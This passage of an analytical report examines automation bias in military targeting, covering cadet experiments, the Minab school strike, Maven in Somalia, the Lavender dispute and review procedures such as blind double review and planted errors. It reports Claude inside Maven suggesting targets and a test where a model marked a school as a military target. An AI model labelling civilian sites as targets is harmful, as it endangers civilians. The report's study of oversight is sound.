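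People may trust software too much even if they approve its recommendations less often than a human analyst's. Suppose officers review 100 strike recommendations, of which 50 are valid. They approve 90 when a human analyst makes the recommendations and 80 when software makes the same ones. The officers clearly prefer human advice, but they still approve at least 30 invalid strikes recommended by the software.

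If the software were as accurate as the human analysts, officers who approved fewer of its recommendations than of the analysts' would be rejecting valid targets for no good reason. If it were less accurate, their caution would be justified and would not count as algorithm aversion. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to compare how often officers accept right and wrong recommendations, as Kahn and colleagues tried to do.

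The finding about source data is ambiguous in the same way. It is some of the best evidence that military personnel respond to information about sources when they see it, which supports keeping that information in the target record. But the extra detail improves decisions only if most of the additional approvals are valid, and the three items could still share one origin. A stronger test would show some participants a source that undermines the recommendation, such as an eight-year-old photograph, and measure whether they approve fewer strikes.

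### Australian cadets and labels on video

Australian researchers studied a faster decision, whether to shoot a person on a screen. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes a 2023 pilot study and recommends a more tightly controlled experiment. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes the follow-up, which the team ran in August and September 2024.

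In the follow-up, 81 trainee officers each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. They played a gunner using a remotely controlled weapon 500 metres away to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. They could shoot by clicking the mouse, but only after positively identifying hostile intent. In one series, a person came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In the other, a person carrying a gun or a phone walked past a colleague. Some clips had no labels, and others had correct or incorrect labels in the style of Athena AI, commercial software that draws labelled boxes around objects on a screen.

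Dobos and colleagues found that neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on whether participants made the correct decision. What the person was carrying made a much larger difference in the cabin series.

The published estimates also give an idea of how often participants were right. If they come from an ordinary logit model, which converts a sum of effects into a probability, then for the higher-resolution clips in the cabin series

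P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(0.84 − 1.72 × d))),

where d is −1 for a rifle and 1 for a camera, and the other features are at their average. This gives about 93 per cent correct decisions for people with rifles and only 29 per cent for people with cameras. On this reading, participants shot most of the people who were holding a camera, so accurate labels had plenty of mistakes to prevent. In the series with the gun and the phone, the same calculation gives about 95 per cent correct decisions, which left little room for labels to help.

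The labels may have had an effect even though the experiment found no significant one. For correct labels in the higher-resolution cabin clips, the estimate was 0.00 with a standard error of 0.21. The data are therefore compatible with 22 to 38 per cent correct decisions in the camera clips, compared with 29 per cent on average. A label that raised the rate from 29 to 38 per cent would prevent about nine mistaken shootings in every 100 such encounters, and an experiment of this size could easily fail to detect that effect.

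Dobos and colleagues offer two explanations for why participants seemed to ignore the labels. The first is that participants had been told the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to disregard them. The second is that people tend to trust their own eyes more than an unfamiliar tool, particularly when the stakes are high. A warning about errors may reduce automation bias but also make useful labels ineffective. A force that gave operators such a warning would have to check whether they also ignored correct labels, such as one marking a clinic.

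The second explanation limits how far the result applies to target records. A gunner who sees the label "rifle" can look at the object in the person's hands, but an operator who sees "ammunition depot" usually can't look inside the building, so she has no observation of her own to trust over the label. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues therefore restrict their conclusion to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident about what they see.

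### What officers say about trust

Survey experiments can cover decisions that are difficult to simulate, such as how to respond in an international crisis. *AI, Trust, and the War Room* (2025), by Lushenko of the U.S. Army War College, examines officers' trust in AI for strategic deliberations. It uses a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge imaginary systems that differ in several features at once, so that the researcher can estimate how much each feature matters. Lushenko found that trust depended on a finely balanced set of technical, operational and oversight considerations. An officer might therefore accept a system for one purpose under close supervision but reject it for another.

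Kahn and colleagues cite this work and an earlier study of American cadets by Lushenko and Robert Sparrow. They write that these military respondents trusted AI in theory but held a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". This is encouraging for forces that want officers to ask about testing and supervision before using a system, and it contradicts the idea that military culture makes people enthusiastic about any new technology.

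People's stated views of AI are a poor guide to whether they will check its advice. In the questionnaire, slightly more of the West Point cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while a clear majority of the public with an opinion agreed. Yet the cadets changed their answers about as often for the AI as for the human analyst, and trust in AI did not predict who followed its wrong advice. The students in the flight-simulator experiments likewise underestimated their software's accuracy but still followed most of its wrong instructions.

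### Whether the results carry over to war

Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias in the Israeli experiments, and the Australian labels had no measurable influence. Officers in a major war may not be equally sceptical, because a wartime targeting cell may differ from the experiments in several ways that affect how much people rely on software.

| Condition | In the experiments | In a busy targeting cell |
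|---|---|---|
| Observation | Participants know that researchers are studying their decisions | Superiors may pay most attention to the number of approvals |
| Workload | One case at a time, such as ten aircraft or twelve clips | A queue of cases alongside radio calls and other tasks |
| Quota | Participants have no number of approvals to reach | Commanders may expect a certain number of targets |
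| Fatigue | The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes | Shifts last for hours and continue for weeks |
| Track record | Half of the advice at West Point was wrong | Operators may have seen weeks of advice that seemed right |
| Order | At West Point, people gave their own answer first | Operators usually see the software's label first |

The track record is probably the most important difference. A long run of correct recommendations makes checking seem like a waste of time. The cadets had no reason to stop checking, because the advice they received over ten rounds was wrong half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera's conclusion that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies.

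Whether people form a judgment before they see the advice also matters. At West Point, participants saw their first answer again on the screen before deciding whether to change it. To follow wrong advice, they had to abandon a judgment they had just made. An operator who sees the label "depot" before she has looked at the building has not yet formed her own judgment. The low rate at West Point may therefore partly reflect a good procedure, which a force could copy, rather than a lasting resistance to bad advice.

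Officers could also approve targets too quickly without being biased towards software. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, attributes the hurried reviews reported in Gaza to a likely mix of automation bias, pressure to approve many targets, and fatigue. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, about 340 a day, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. An officer who distrusts the software may still approve its nominations if her commander expects a certain number each day.

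Kahn and colleagues also argue that if senior leaders write standard procedures telling personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with those leaders, and testing individual officers for automation bias will not reveal it. They suggest experiments with whole teams, which could show, for example, whether an analyst holds to their doubts when a superior wants a decision.

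Officers could also be more careful in war than in an experiment, because their mistakes can kill people. The rates in war are therefore not necessarily higher than those in the laboratory.

Shereshevsky replies that the critics have had even less evidence for the opposite claim. Legal and ethical scholars often assume that decision-makers will defer to software until their approval becomes a formality. In his view, these scholars seldom support this with data from military settings and overlook research on algorithm aversion in high-risk decisions. He argues that repeating the assumption does not make it true, though he describes his own experiment as a single study with clear limitations.

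This is a fair criticism of claims that automation bias among soldiers is an established fact. It is less convincing as reassurance, because many critics worry about what happens after weeks of fast, mostly correct recommendations, which none of these experiments reproduced. The Israeli result shows that officers may be wary of a system when they first judge its recommendations. The flight-simulator students, whose aid was usually right, show how people can behave once they are used to an aid. The same officer could therefore be wary of a system in her first week and rely on it too much by her tenth.

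Researchers could test this directly with software that is right 99 per cent of the time. If they expected rates like the 8 and 18 per cent at West Point, they would need about 180 wrong recommendations in each condition for an 80 per cent chance of detecting whether officers follow wrong advice more often at the end of a long run than at the beginning. At one mistake in 100, that means 18,000 recommendations per condition, or 50 hours of work at ten seconds each. Eighteen officers could do this in less than three hours apiece, but the researchers would need more officers because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. The officers in the late condition would also have to work with the software for days or weeks beforehand, which would probably cost far more than the test.

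## What happened in real operations

Real operations have features that the experiments lacked, such as long shifts, large numbers of targets and software that operators have used for months. Real events are also much harder to interpret. Armed forces rarely disclose which strikes involved which software, investigators often keep their findings secret, and researchers cannot rerun a war without the software to see what difference it made.

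### How a school stayed on the target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The strike killed more children than any other American targeting error this century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The article carries a Bloomberg investigation that relies mainly on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

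The school was in a building that had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, reports that the building was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016. Workers fenced it off, took down watchtowers, opened three public entrances, painted the walls blue and pink, and painted a sports field on the asphalt. The IRGC navy kept using other buildings on the same block. A record that described the whole compound as military was therefore still partly correct, which may have made the mistake harder to notice.

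American analysts saw the changes in 2019 but logged them in a tool with no link to the main target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that people reviewed the building several times but never updated the database. The DIA therefore still listed the building as part of the base in 2026. Officers at U.S. Central Command reportedly used this entry to produce the strike coordinates without checking it against current images.

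NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials relied on seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. That age is puzzling, because seven years before the strike was early 2019, and a commercial image from 2018 already showed painted walls, a football pitch and markings for children's games. The images may have been older than reported or too coarse to show such details. Staff may also have seen the markings and, with the label "military" in front of them, not recognised a school. A newer photograph would have solved the first two problems but not necessarily the third.

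In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg that the order shortened the time for finalising targets. If rechecking a record takes half a working day, as assumed earlier, 100 analysts would need five days to recheck 1,000 records. That is a large effort, but it is possible because staff can check fixed sites before a war starts.

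Vetting is one of several other checks that could have caught the mistake, but it is optional in American doctrine. The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but that it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign.

Specialists in protecting civilians did not review the site either, according to the Bloomberg investigation. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Pentagon launched a strategy in 2022 that called for mapping where civilians are before an attack, and that the administration ended the programme in 2025. Current and former officials told her that, across many operations, the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the following year. The argument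 is more specific for Minab, where anyone who looked for schools near the base would have had a good chance of finding this one, because it had been online for years.

CNN's sources made the more serious allegation, still unconfirmed, that commanders had set aside alerts about old records.

### What is official and what is disputed

Very little of this is official. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and a Pentagon spokesperson told Bloomberg that the incident was still under investigation. President Trump at first blamed Iran, then said in July that nobody would ever be able to say what happened. Admiral Cooper, who ordered the full investigation, promised Congress in May to be transparent about it. Officials say the report has been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon has not released it.

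Video and pictures of fragments, as well as unnamed officials' accounts, indicate that the missiles were American. Bellingcat, which investigates using public sources, established the location of a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval facility next to the school on the same day. Weapons experts examined pictures of fragments for NBC News and CNN and found the fragments consistent with Tomahawk parts. No country in the war other than the United States is known to have Tomahawks.

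Published accounts differ on several other points.

| Question | Accounts |
|---|---|
| Deaths | More than 150, including at least 123 children (Bloomberg); at least 165 (Just Security); 175, including 168 schoolgirls (Iranian authorities) |
| Missiles | Two, which hit the building and its grounds (Bloomberg); three (Just Security) |
| Separation from the base | Between 2013 and 2016 (Just Security); walls and entrances complete by 2017 (NDTV) |
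| Part played by AI | Unlikely to have caused the error (officials soon after the strike); staff relied on it too much (officials in September) |

Fakti.bg's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175* gives the Iranian figures. The number and timing of the missiles might matter to how the mistake happened, though the exact toll does not. Just Security reports that after the first hit the principal moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents, and that the second missile struck that room. If someone could still have redirected or stopped the later missiles, a person watching the site had a last chance to notice the children. Otherwise, every useful check had to come before launch.

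### Maven's part

The two statements about AI in the table are compatible because the early one concerns where the error came from and the later one concerns why nobody caught it. Everything published so far points to the DIA's entry as the source of the error, which people created and failed to correct. New software can pass on an old label without malfunctioning, and the label may look more reliable as a result. Just Security raises the possibility that Maven gave the classification "a false aura of analytical confidence".

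Claude, the language model built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to earlier reports that The Decoder cites, but the school in Minab was not necessarily one of them. The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. Maven may have proposed the building, ranked it after people had proposed it, or simply displayed it. If Maven proposed the school, it turned an outdated record into a recommendation, but if it only displayed the school, the main complaint would be that nothing on the screen stopped the operator.

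Palantir says that it is not responsible for the data and that there is no evidence its software caused the error. Louis Mosley, who heads the company in Britain and Europe, told the BBC that responsibility "always remains with the military organization", as quoted in International Business Times' *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War*. Palantir did not write the entry, but its customers buy Maven because it brings together data from many sources, so it is reasonable to ask whether the software compares those sources or only displays them.

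Palantir reportedly built rechecking tools after the strike, which suggests that such checks were technically possible, but they might not have caught this mistake. To find it, a tool would have had to check the target database against recent images, a public map or the system that held the 2019 remark, because comparing the database with itself would have shown nothing wrong.

Recent images might not have been enough if software had interpreted them. Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI models, gave current models satellite pictures of Minab from 2024 and 2025 and asked them to mark or rank military targets. One picture showed a playground with children. According to Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a military target in 69 per cent of ordinary runs.

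Results differed widely between companies. Actualno's *Цивилни, линейки и училища са военни цели* reports that Anthropic's models did worst and OpenAI's were among the best, although they too made mistakes. Anthropic replied that such uses clearly break its rules and that the test measured image recognition, not Claude's role in any real operation. The second point does limit what the test shows, since Maven uses its own vision models and has other data. The test also asked for targets in a picture that contained a real base, which may encourage a model to mark too much. Still, if a force replaced a seven-year-old photograph with a new one and had a model label it, the current image could get the same wrong label.

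### Provenance, abstention and reliance at Minab

The evidence is strongest for a failure of provenance. The correct information was in the American intelligence system seven years before the strike, but it was not linked to the entry it contradicted. The entry also combined a school and a naval base under one label. Linking the 2019 remark to the entry would have taken very little effort compared with any other measure that might have saved the school. Someone would still have had to read the remark and act on it, which was not certain, since people had reviewed the building without updating the record.

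The targeting process also failed to abstain. The building was a fixed site whose use had not been recently confirmed, yet it still went forward for attack. The expiry rule described earlier would have blocked approval until someone checked again. If CNN's sources are right, the platform produced a warning, but commanders could dismiss it. A block would have delayed some attacks. If 300 of the day's 1,000 targets had expired records, rechecking them would have taken 150 working days, or a week for 30 analysts. Without the extra analysts, commanders would have had to leave some valid targets for later.

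Overreliance on AI is the hardest failure to establish, although headlines about Minab emphasise it most. Officials who speak of overreliance could mean that staff expected Maven to catch outdated records, that staff accepted a target because it appeared on Maven's screen, or that commanders planned a pace that was possible only if people checked very little. These explanations call for different remedies, because training operators to distrust software would do little good if the schedule gave them no time to check.

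Staff may also have trusted the DIA more than they trusted Maven. Relying on an official database that other people maintain is not automation bias, even if a computer displays the entry. In 1999, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after American planners reportedly relied on an outdated map, with no AI involved. An error of this kind can therefore happen without Maven, but Maven may have made it more likely by increasing the number of targets. Palantir's chief technology officer says AI allowed American forces to carry out more than twice as many strikes a day with far fewer analysts, which also leaves fewer people to notice a mistake.

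Requiring more people to sign off would not have solved the problem. Suppose an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each have a 70 per cent chance of noticing an outdated record if they look at current images independently. All three would miss only 2.7 per cent of such records. If they all relied on the same database entry instead, they could miss every one. Just Security makes this point about military lawyers' reviews of targets, saying that a review that starts from the outdated DIA classification would not have revealed the error.

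Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told reporters that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that the targeting career field had declined over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could already barely find people for it. The shortage he describes began before the software spread, so better software will not fix it by itself.

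### Somalia before and after Maven

A single strike cannot show whether Maven makes civilian deaths more or less common. In November 2026, Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, studied this question in Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the U.S. military introduced the first Maven models there in December 2017, at an airbase used by special forces. Developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage.

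Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures for the two years on either side. The last row below is a simple division.

| Alleged U.S. strikes in Somalia | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum count | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
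| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from a rise in deaths per strike.

The second change, a rise from 14 to 20 per cent, could easily be due to chance because it is based on only about 9 of 64 strikes in the first period and 31 of 153 in the second. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 17. Researchers would need nearly 600 strikes in each period for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

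The larger problem is that other things changed at about the same time. In early 2017, months before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". This loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased strikes and deaths without new software.

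The timing favours the rule change as an explanation for the first surge. Amnesty International, cited in an AFP report on SpaceWar, counted 34 American strikes in 2017 after the designation, more than in the previous five years combined, followed by 47 in 2018 and 24 in the first two months of 2019. If the 34 strikes fell between April and December, that is about 3.8 a month, compared with 3.9 a month in 2018, the first full year with Maven. The rate barely changed when Maven arrived, although it roughly tripled in early 2019. Maven could have contributed to that rise if it took a year to become useful, but so could a change in the campaign.

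The "before" period in the Airwars comparison also includes about nine months of looser rules. The two periods therefore differ in software and in how long the looser rules applied, and the totals cannot separate these effects.

Counts of U.S. strikes and civilian deaths in Somalia are uncertain. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several countries operate there, so broad criteria can attribute another country's strike to the United States. Strict criteria would miss covert American strikes. Totals also change with new information. In February 2020, Airwars put civilian deaths since 2007 at between 71 and 139, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020). The minimum for just the four years in the new comparison is now 104. The U.S. military's own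 count is hardly a better guide, since it had acknowledged two deaths as of February 2020.

To isolate Maven's effect, researchers would need to compare strikes that used it with similar strikes, under the same rules, that did not. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used Maven, and Shabibi acknowledges that this makes it almost impossible to draw significant conclusions about AI's role. He claims more narrowly that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm in Somalia, as its advocates say such software does. The figures support that claim, though they don't show that Maven increased harm either. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but its published reply contains no casualty data.

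Shabibi also describes a strike in which Maven's role is known. During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, most American surveillance was aimed at his compound near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The blast killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The U.S. military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

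If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle. A detection does not establish who is inside, and people had to judge that during a raid. Without the alert, they might never have considered the vehicle. Software that finds more objects can therefore lead to more mistaken attacks even if every detection is accurate, because each detection adds a decision that somebody may get wrong.

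### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known claims that approving targets was a formality are about Lavender, an Israeli database that reportedly scores people by their likely links to armed groups. The claims come from an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, which +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had at one point listed as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that it was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

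According to the investigation, the error rate came from a manual check of several hundred people the system had selected. It is therefore the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged, the figure that matters most to someone approving a target. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake. But the check was for links to Hamas, which also employed police and civil defence workers. A link to Hamas does not by itself make someone a fighter, so the share of lawful targets could have been lower than 90 per cent.

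An average accuracy figure can also hide how much the number of errors depends on where commanders set the threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that the 20,000 highest-scoring people are correctly listed 95 per cent of the time, and the next 17,000 only 84 per cent. The full list is about 90 per cent correct, but about 2,700 of its 3,700 errors are in the second group. An order to lower the threshold and produce more targets would then account for nearly three-quarters of the errors, with no change to the software. Abraham's sources did describe pressure for more targets and said that the number of people listed depended on where officers set the threshold.

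The Israeli military disputed the account in a statement to The Guardian. It denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces may attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently. The disagreement may be partly about words, since a database can contain scores that rank people. The important factual dispute is whether officers did examine each target independently. Six interviews cannot show how common the 20-second review was, and the military has not released records that would settle the question.

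The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a single strike. Even a list that identified every fighter correctly would not have prevented those deaths, because the order allowed officers to risk them.

The 20-second checks may likewise reflect policy rather than automation bias. If senior officers had decided that each name on the list needed only a brief check, an officer who spent 20 seconds on one was following instructions. At that pace, one person could check 37,000 names in 26 eight-hour shifts. Teaching reviewers about automation bias would change little unless commanders also gave them more time and something to check besides the target's sex.

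### Patriot and Vincennes

People arguing about how far operators should trust machines often cite two older air-defence accidents, usually as evidence for opposite conclusions. Air-defence operators have minutes or seconds to respond to a possible attack.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, the system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and a battery shot it down, killing both crew members. On 2 April, the system mistook an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile, and Patriot missiles destroyed it, killing the pilot. The usual lesson is that operators trusted the automation too much.

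The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, supported much of that view in a January 2005 report. It found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the army trained operators to trust the software. This approach suited heavy missile attacks, but the board counted only nine engagements of ballistic missiles in the war, against some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. If the software mistook one flight in 4,500 for a missile, it would produce about nine false alarms, as many as there were real missiles. An operator who trusted an alarm because the system was accurate in tests would have overlooked how rare missiles were compared with friendly flights.

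On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter. The case is the usual counterexample to automation bias because some accounts claim that Aegis, the ship's combat system, had identified the airliner correctly and that the crew overruled it.

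The U.S. Navy's official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports only part of this. The ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing and sending a transponder code of a type that airliners use, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, and one reported a code associated with Iranian F-14s. Aegis had therefore measured the flight correctly. But its radar could not distinguish an airliner from a fighter, and identifying the aircraft was the crew's job, so there was no correct identification for them to overrule. The inquiry concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major part.

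The Vincennes case is weak evidence that operators should accept a machine's recommendations, because Aegis did not recommend treating the aircraft as civilian. It is much better evidence that people under stress can misread accurate data when they expect an attack. The Patriot crews, by contrast, saw a wrong classification, so a general instruction to trust machines more could have made the Patriot losses worse. Telling the Vincennes crew to trust machines less would not have helped them read the altitude correctly.

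The Fogarty inquiry also recommended looking into ways to show on the ship's large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, a remedy unrelated to the crew's level of trust. The large screens did not show this, so someone had to compare altitude readings over time on a smaller display.

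## Procedures that make review more than a formality

An officer who spends 20 seconds on a target has the authority to reject it but little chance of finding a reason to. Armed forces can improve that chance by changing what reviewers see first, how many cases they handle and who checks their work. Nearly all of these measures take time, so their value depends on how much time reviewers have.

### The arithmetic of review

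Suppose ten reviewers each work an eight-hour shift, with no breaks or other duties. Together they have 4,800 minutes a day.

| Nominations a day | Time for each | Time if two people review each one | Reviewers needed for a 20-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4.8 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 42 |
| 5,000 | 58 seconds | 29 seconds | 209 |

A force needs 59 people to have 42 reviewers on duty every day if each person works five days a week, before allowing for leave and illness. The workload can also peak well above the average. If half of the 1,000 nominations arrive within two hours and cannot wait, the ten reviewers have only 2.4 minutes for each.

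An article in War on the Rocks gives a figure of about 86 seconds per decision for 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, which assumes that one person reviews every case in turn. Ten reviewers on duty around the clock would have 14.4 minutes for each case, although that requires 30 people a day. The number of strikes therefore doesn't show how long anyone looked at a target unless we also know the number of reviewers.

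### Judging before seeing the advice

A military force could copy the sequence used in the West Point experiment, where people gave their own answer before they saw any advice. The screen would show the images and reports first, without the software's label or score.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this procedure and two similar ones on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute for it. Simulated software identified the right ingredient in three-quarters of the photographs. In the ordinary designs, people immediately saw its suggestion with an explanation. In the other three designs, which the researchers call cognitive forcing functions, people had to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it.

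| Picking out the ingredient | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs | No software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the software was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the software when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | Does not apply |
| Correct on all photographs | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance but did not remove it. When the software was wrong, people using these designs still did much worse than people who had no software. The three designs did not differ reliably, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first over a simple delay.

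Forcing people to think may also have made them reject some good advice. The published averages imply that, on photographs the software got right, people were also right about 72 per cent of the time with the ordinary designs and 67 per cent with the forcing ones. This difference could be due to chance, but it would matter for software that is nearly always right. In 1,000 recommendations with 10 errors, forcing would correct about two more errors and cause about 50 new mistakes. This is another reason to treat a reviewer's objection as grounds for a longer check, not as the final decision.

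Users may also resist the procedure. People found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the software was wrong. A military that chooses software by user satisfaction could end up with the least safe version.

Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether people should make their own judgment before seeing the software's. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with a total of 19,774 participants. In one, people who saw the software's assessment before judging a defendant's guilt were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. In another, doctors who saw the software's diagnosis first were more accurate overall but were also more influenced by its mistakes. Doctors who made their own diagnosis first sometimes clung to it when the software disagreed, and sometimes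 trusted the software too much later because it had agreed with them.

For targeting, the software would also have to hide the old label in the target record, because a reviewer who reads "ammunition depot" there before forming a judgment has already seen the advice. If recording a first judgment takes one minute, doing so for 1,000 nominations takes almost 17 of the ten reviewers' 80 hours.

### Giving a reason or checking one source

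A less demanding measure is to require the reviewer to do something that shows she has looked at the evidence. A reminder is not enough. In Skitka's second flight-simulator study, half of the participants saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the computer, and it made no difference to their errors. Students who were told that they must verify every instruction followed an average of 3.31 of the six wrong ones, which was not reliably better than the 3.84 among students told only that they could do so.

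A force could instead ask a question that the reviewer can answer only by opening the source, such as "When did anyone last photograph the inside of this building?" The software can compare the answer with the record and return the case if they differ. For the hypothetical depot, the answer would be "never", which is also a reason to look again.

There is indirect evidence that compulsory checks would help. In an experiment that Romeo and Conti review, 93 people chose job candidates with the help of an AI dashboard. Those who examined its recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. But more careful people may be better at the task anyway, so this does not prove that compulsory checks would help everyone.

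Written reasons are harder to verify than dates. A reviewer with a long queue can paste "consistent with imagery" into every case, and a language model could write a different plausible reason for each one. Changing the question from case to case makes this harder but also slows honest reviewers.

### A second reviewer with different evidence

In blind double review, a second person examines the nomination without knowing what the first decided. Seeing the first reviewer's approval could influence the second as much as a label from the software. Romeo and Conti describe a study of 265 doctors who tended to follow diagnostic advice whether it supposedly came from an AI or from a human expert. The pairs in Skitka's simulator shared one screen, so their poor results don't show how well blind review would work.

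Hiding the verdict does not make two reviewers independent if both rely on the same database. Let s be the share of invalid nominations that look valid because the shared record is wrong, and m the share of the others that each reviewer misses. If k reviewers check against that record, then

P(all of them miss the error) = s + (1 − s) × mᵏ.

Suppose the record misleads every reviewer on 40 per cent of invalid nominations (s), and each reviewer independently misses 30 per cent of the rest (m). One reviewer misses 58 per cent of all invalid nominations, two together miss 45 per cent and three together miss 42 per cent. Adding more reviewers cannot reduce this below 40 per cent.

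Suppose the second reviewer uses recent images and public maps instead of the database, and misses 30 per cent of invalid nominations regardless of why they are invalid. The two reviewers together miss about 17 per cent (0.58 × 0.3). In this example, having the second reviewer use different evidence reduces errors far more than adding a third signature would.

Double review halves the time available for each case and produces more false alarms. If each reviewer independently and wrongly objects to 10 per cent of valid nominations, and either objection leads to a longer check, 19 per cent of valid nominations will need one. For 1,000 mostly valid nominations, that means about 190 checks, which would take about 63 hours at 20 minutes each. A force with ten reviewers could therefore limit blind review to targets near protected sites and a random sample of the rest.

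### Minimum times and caps

Software can keep the approval button inactive for the first few minutes or limit how many cases each reviewer handles an hour. The closest test of a minimum review time is the 30-second wait in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. In a study of 40 people covered in Romeo and Conti's review, people with more time to look before they saw the advice relied more on their own judgment, and people with little time to decide afterwards were more influenced by it. At least part of the wait should therefore come before the label appears.

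A mandatory delay does not ensure that reviewers think about the case. A reviewer can answer messages until the button becomes active, and a three-minute minimum may become the normal time for every case, including those that need 20 minutes.

A cap on each reviewer's hourly caseload makes a shortage of reviewers visible. If the cap is 12 cases, ten reviewers working eight hours each can process 960 nominations a day. If the software produces 1,000, 40 will wait, and if it produces 5,000, more than 4,000 will. The commander then has to add reviewers, drop targets or lift the cap. Without a cap, reviewers would probably handle the extra nominations by spending less time on each case, and nobody would have to decide openly to allow that.

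### Planted errors

Even when software is rarely wrong, supervisors can measure how well reviewers catch mistakes by planting nominations they know are invalid. Researchers use the same technique. Skitka, for example, planted wrong computer instructions in the flight simulator.

If one nomination in 100 is a plant, ten reviewers who share 1,000 cases a day will each see about one plant a day. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 in a month has a detection rate of 70 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 48 to 85 per cent, which is too wide to rank individual reviewers. If all ten together catch 140 of 200, the interval narrows to between 63 and 76 per cent.

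The detection rate d also gives an estimate of the real errors that got through:

errors missed ≈ errors caught × (1 − d) / d.

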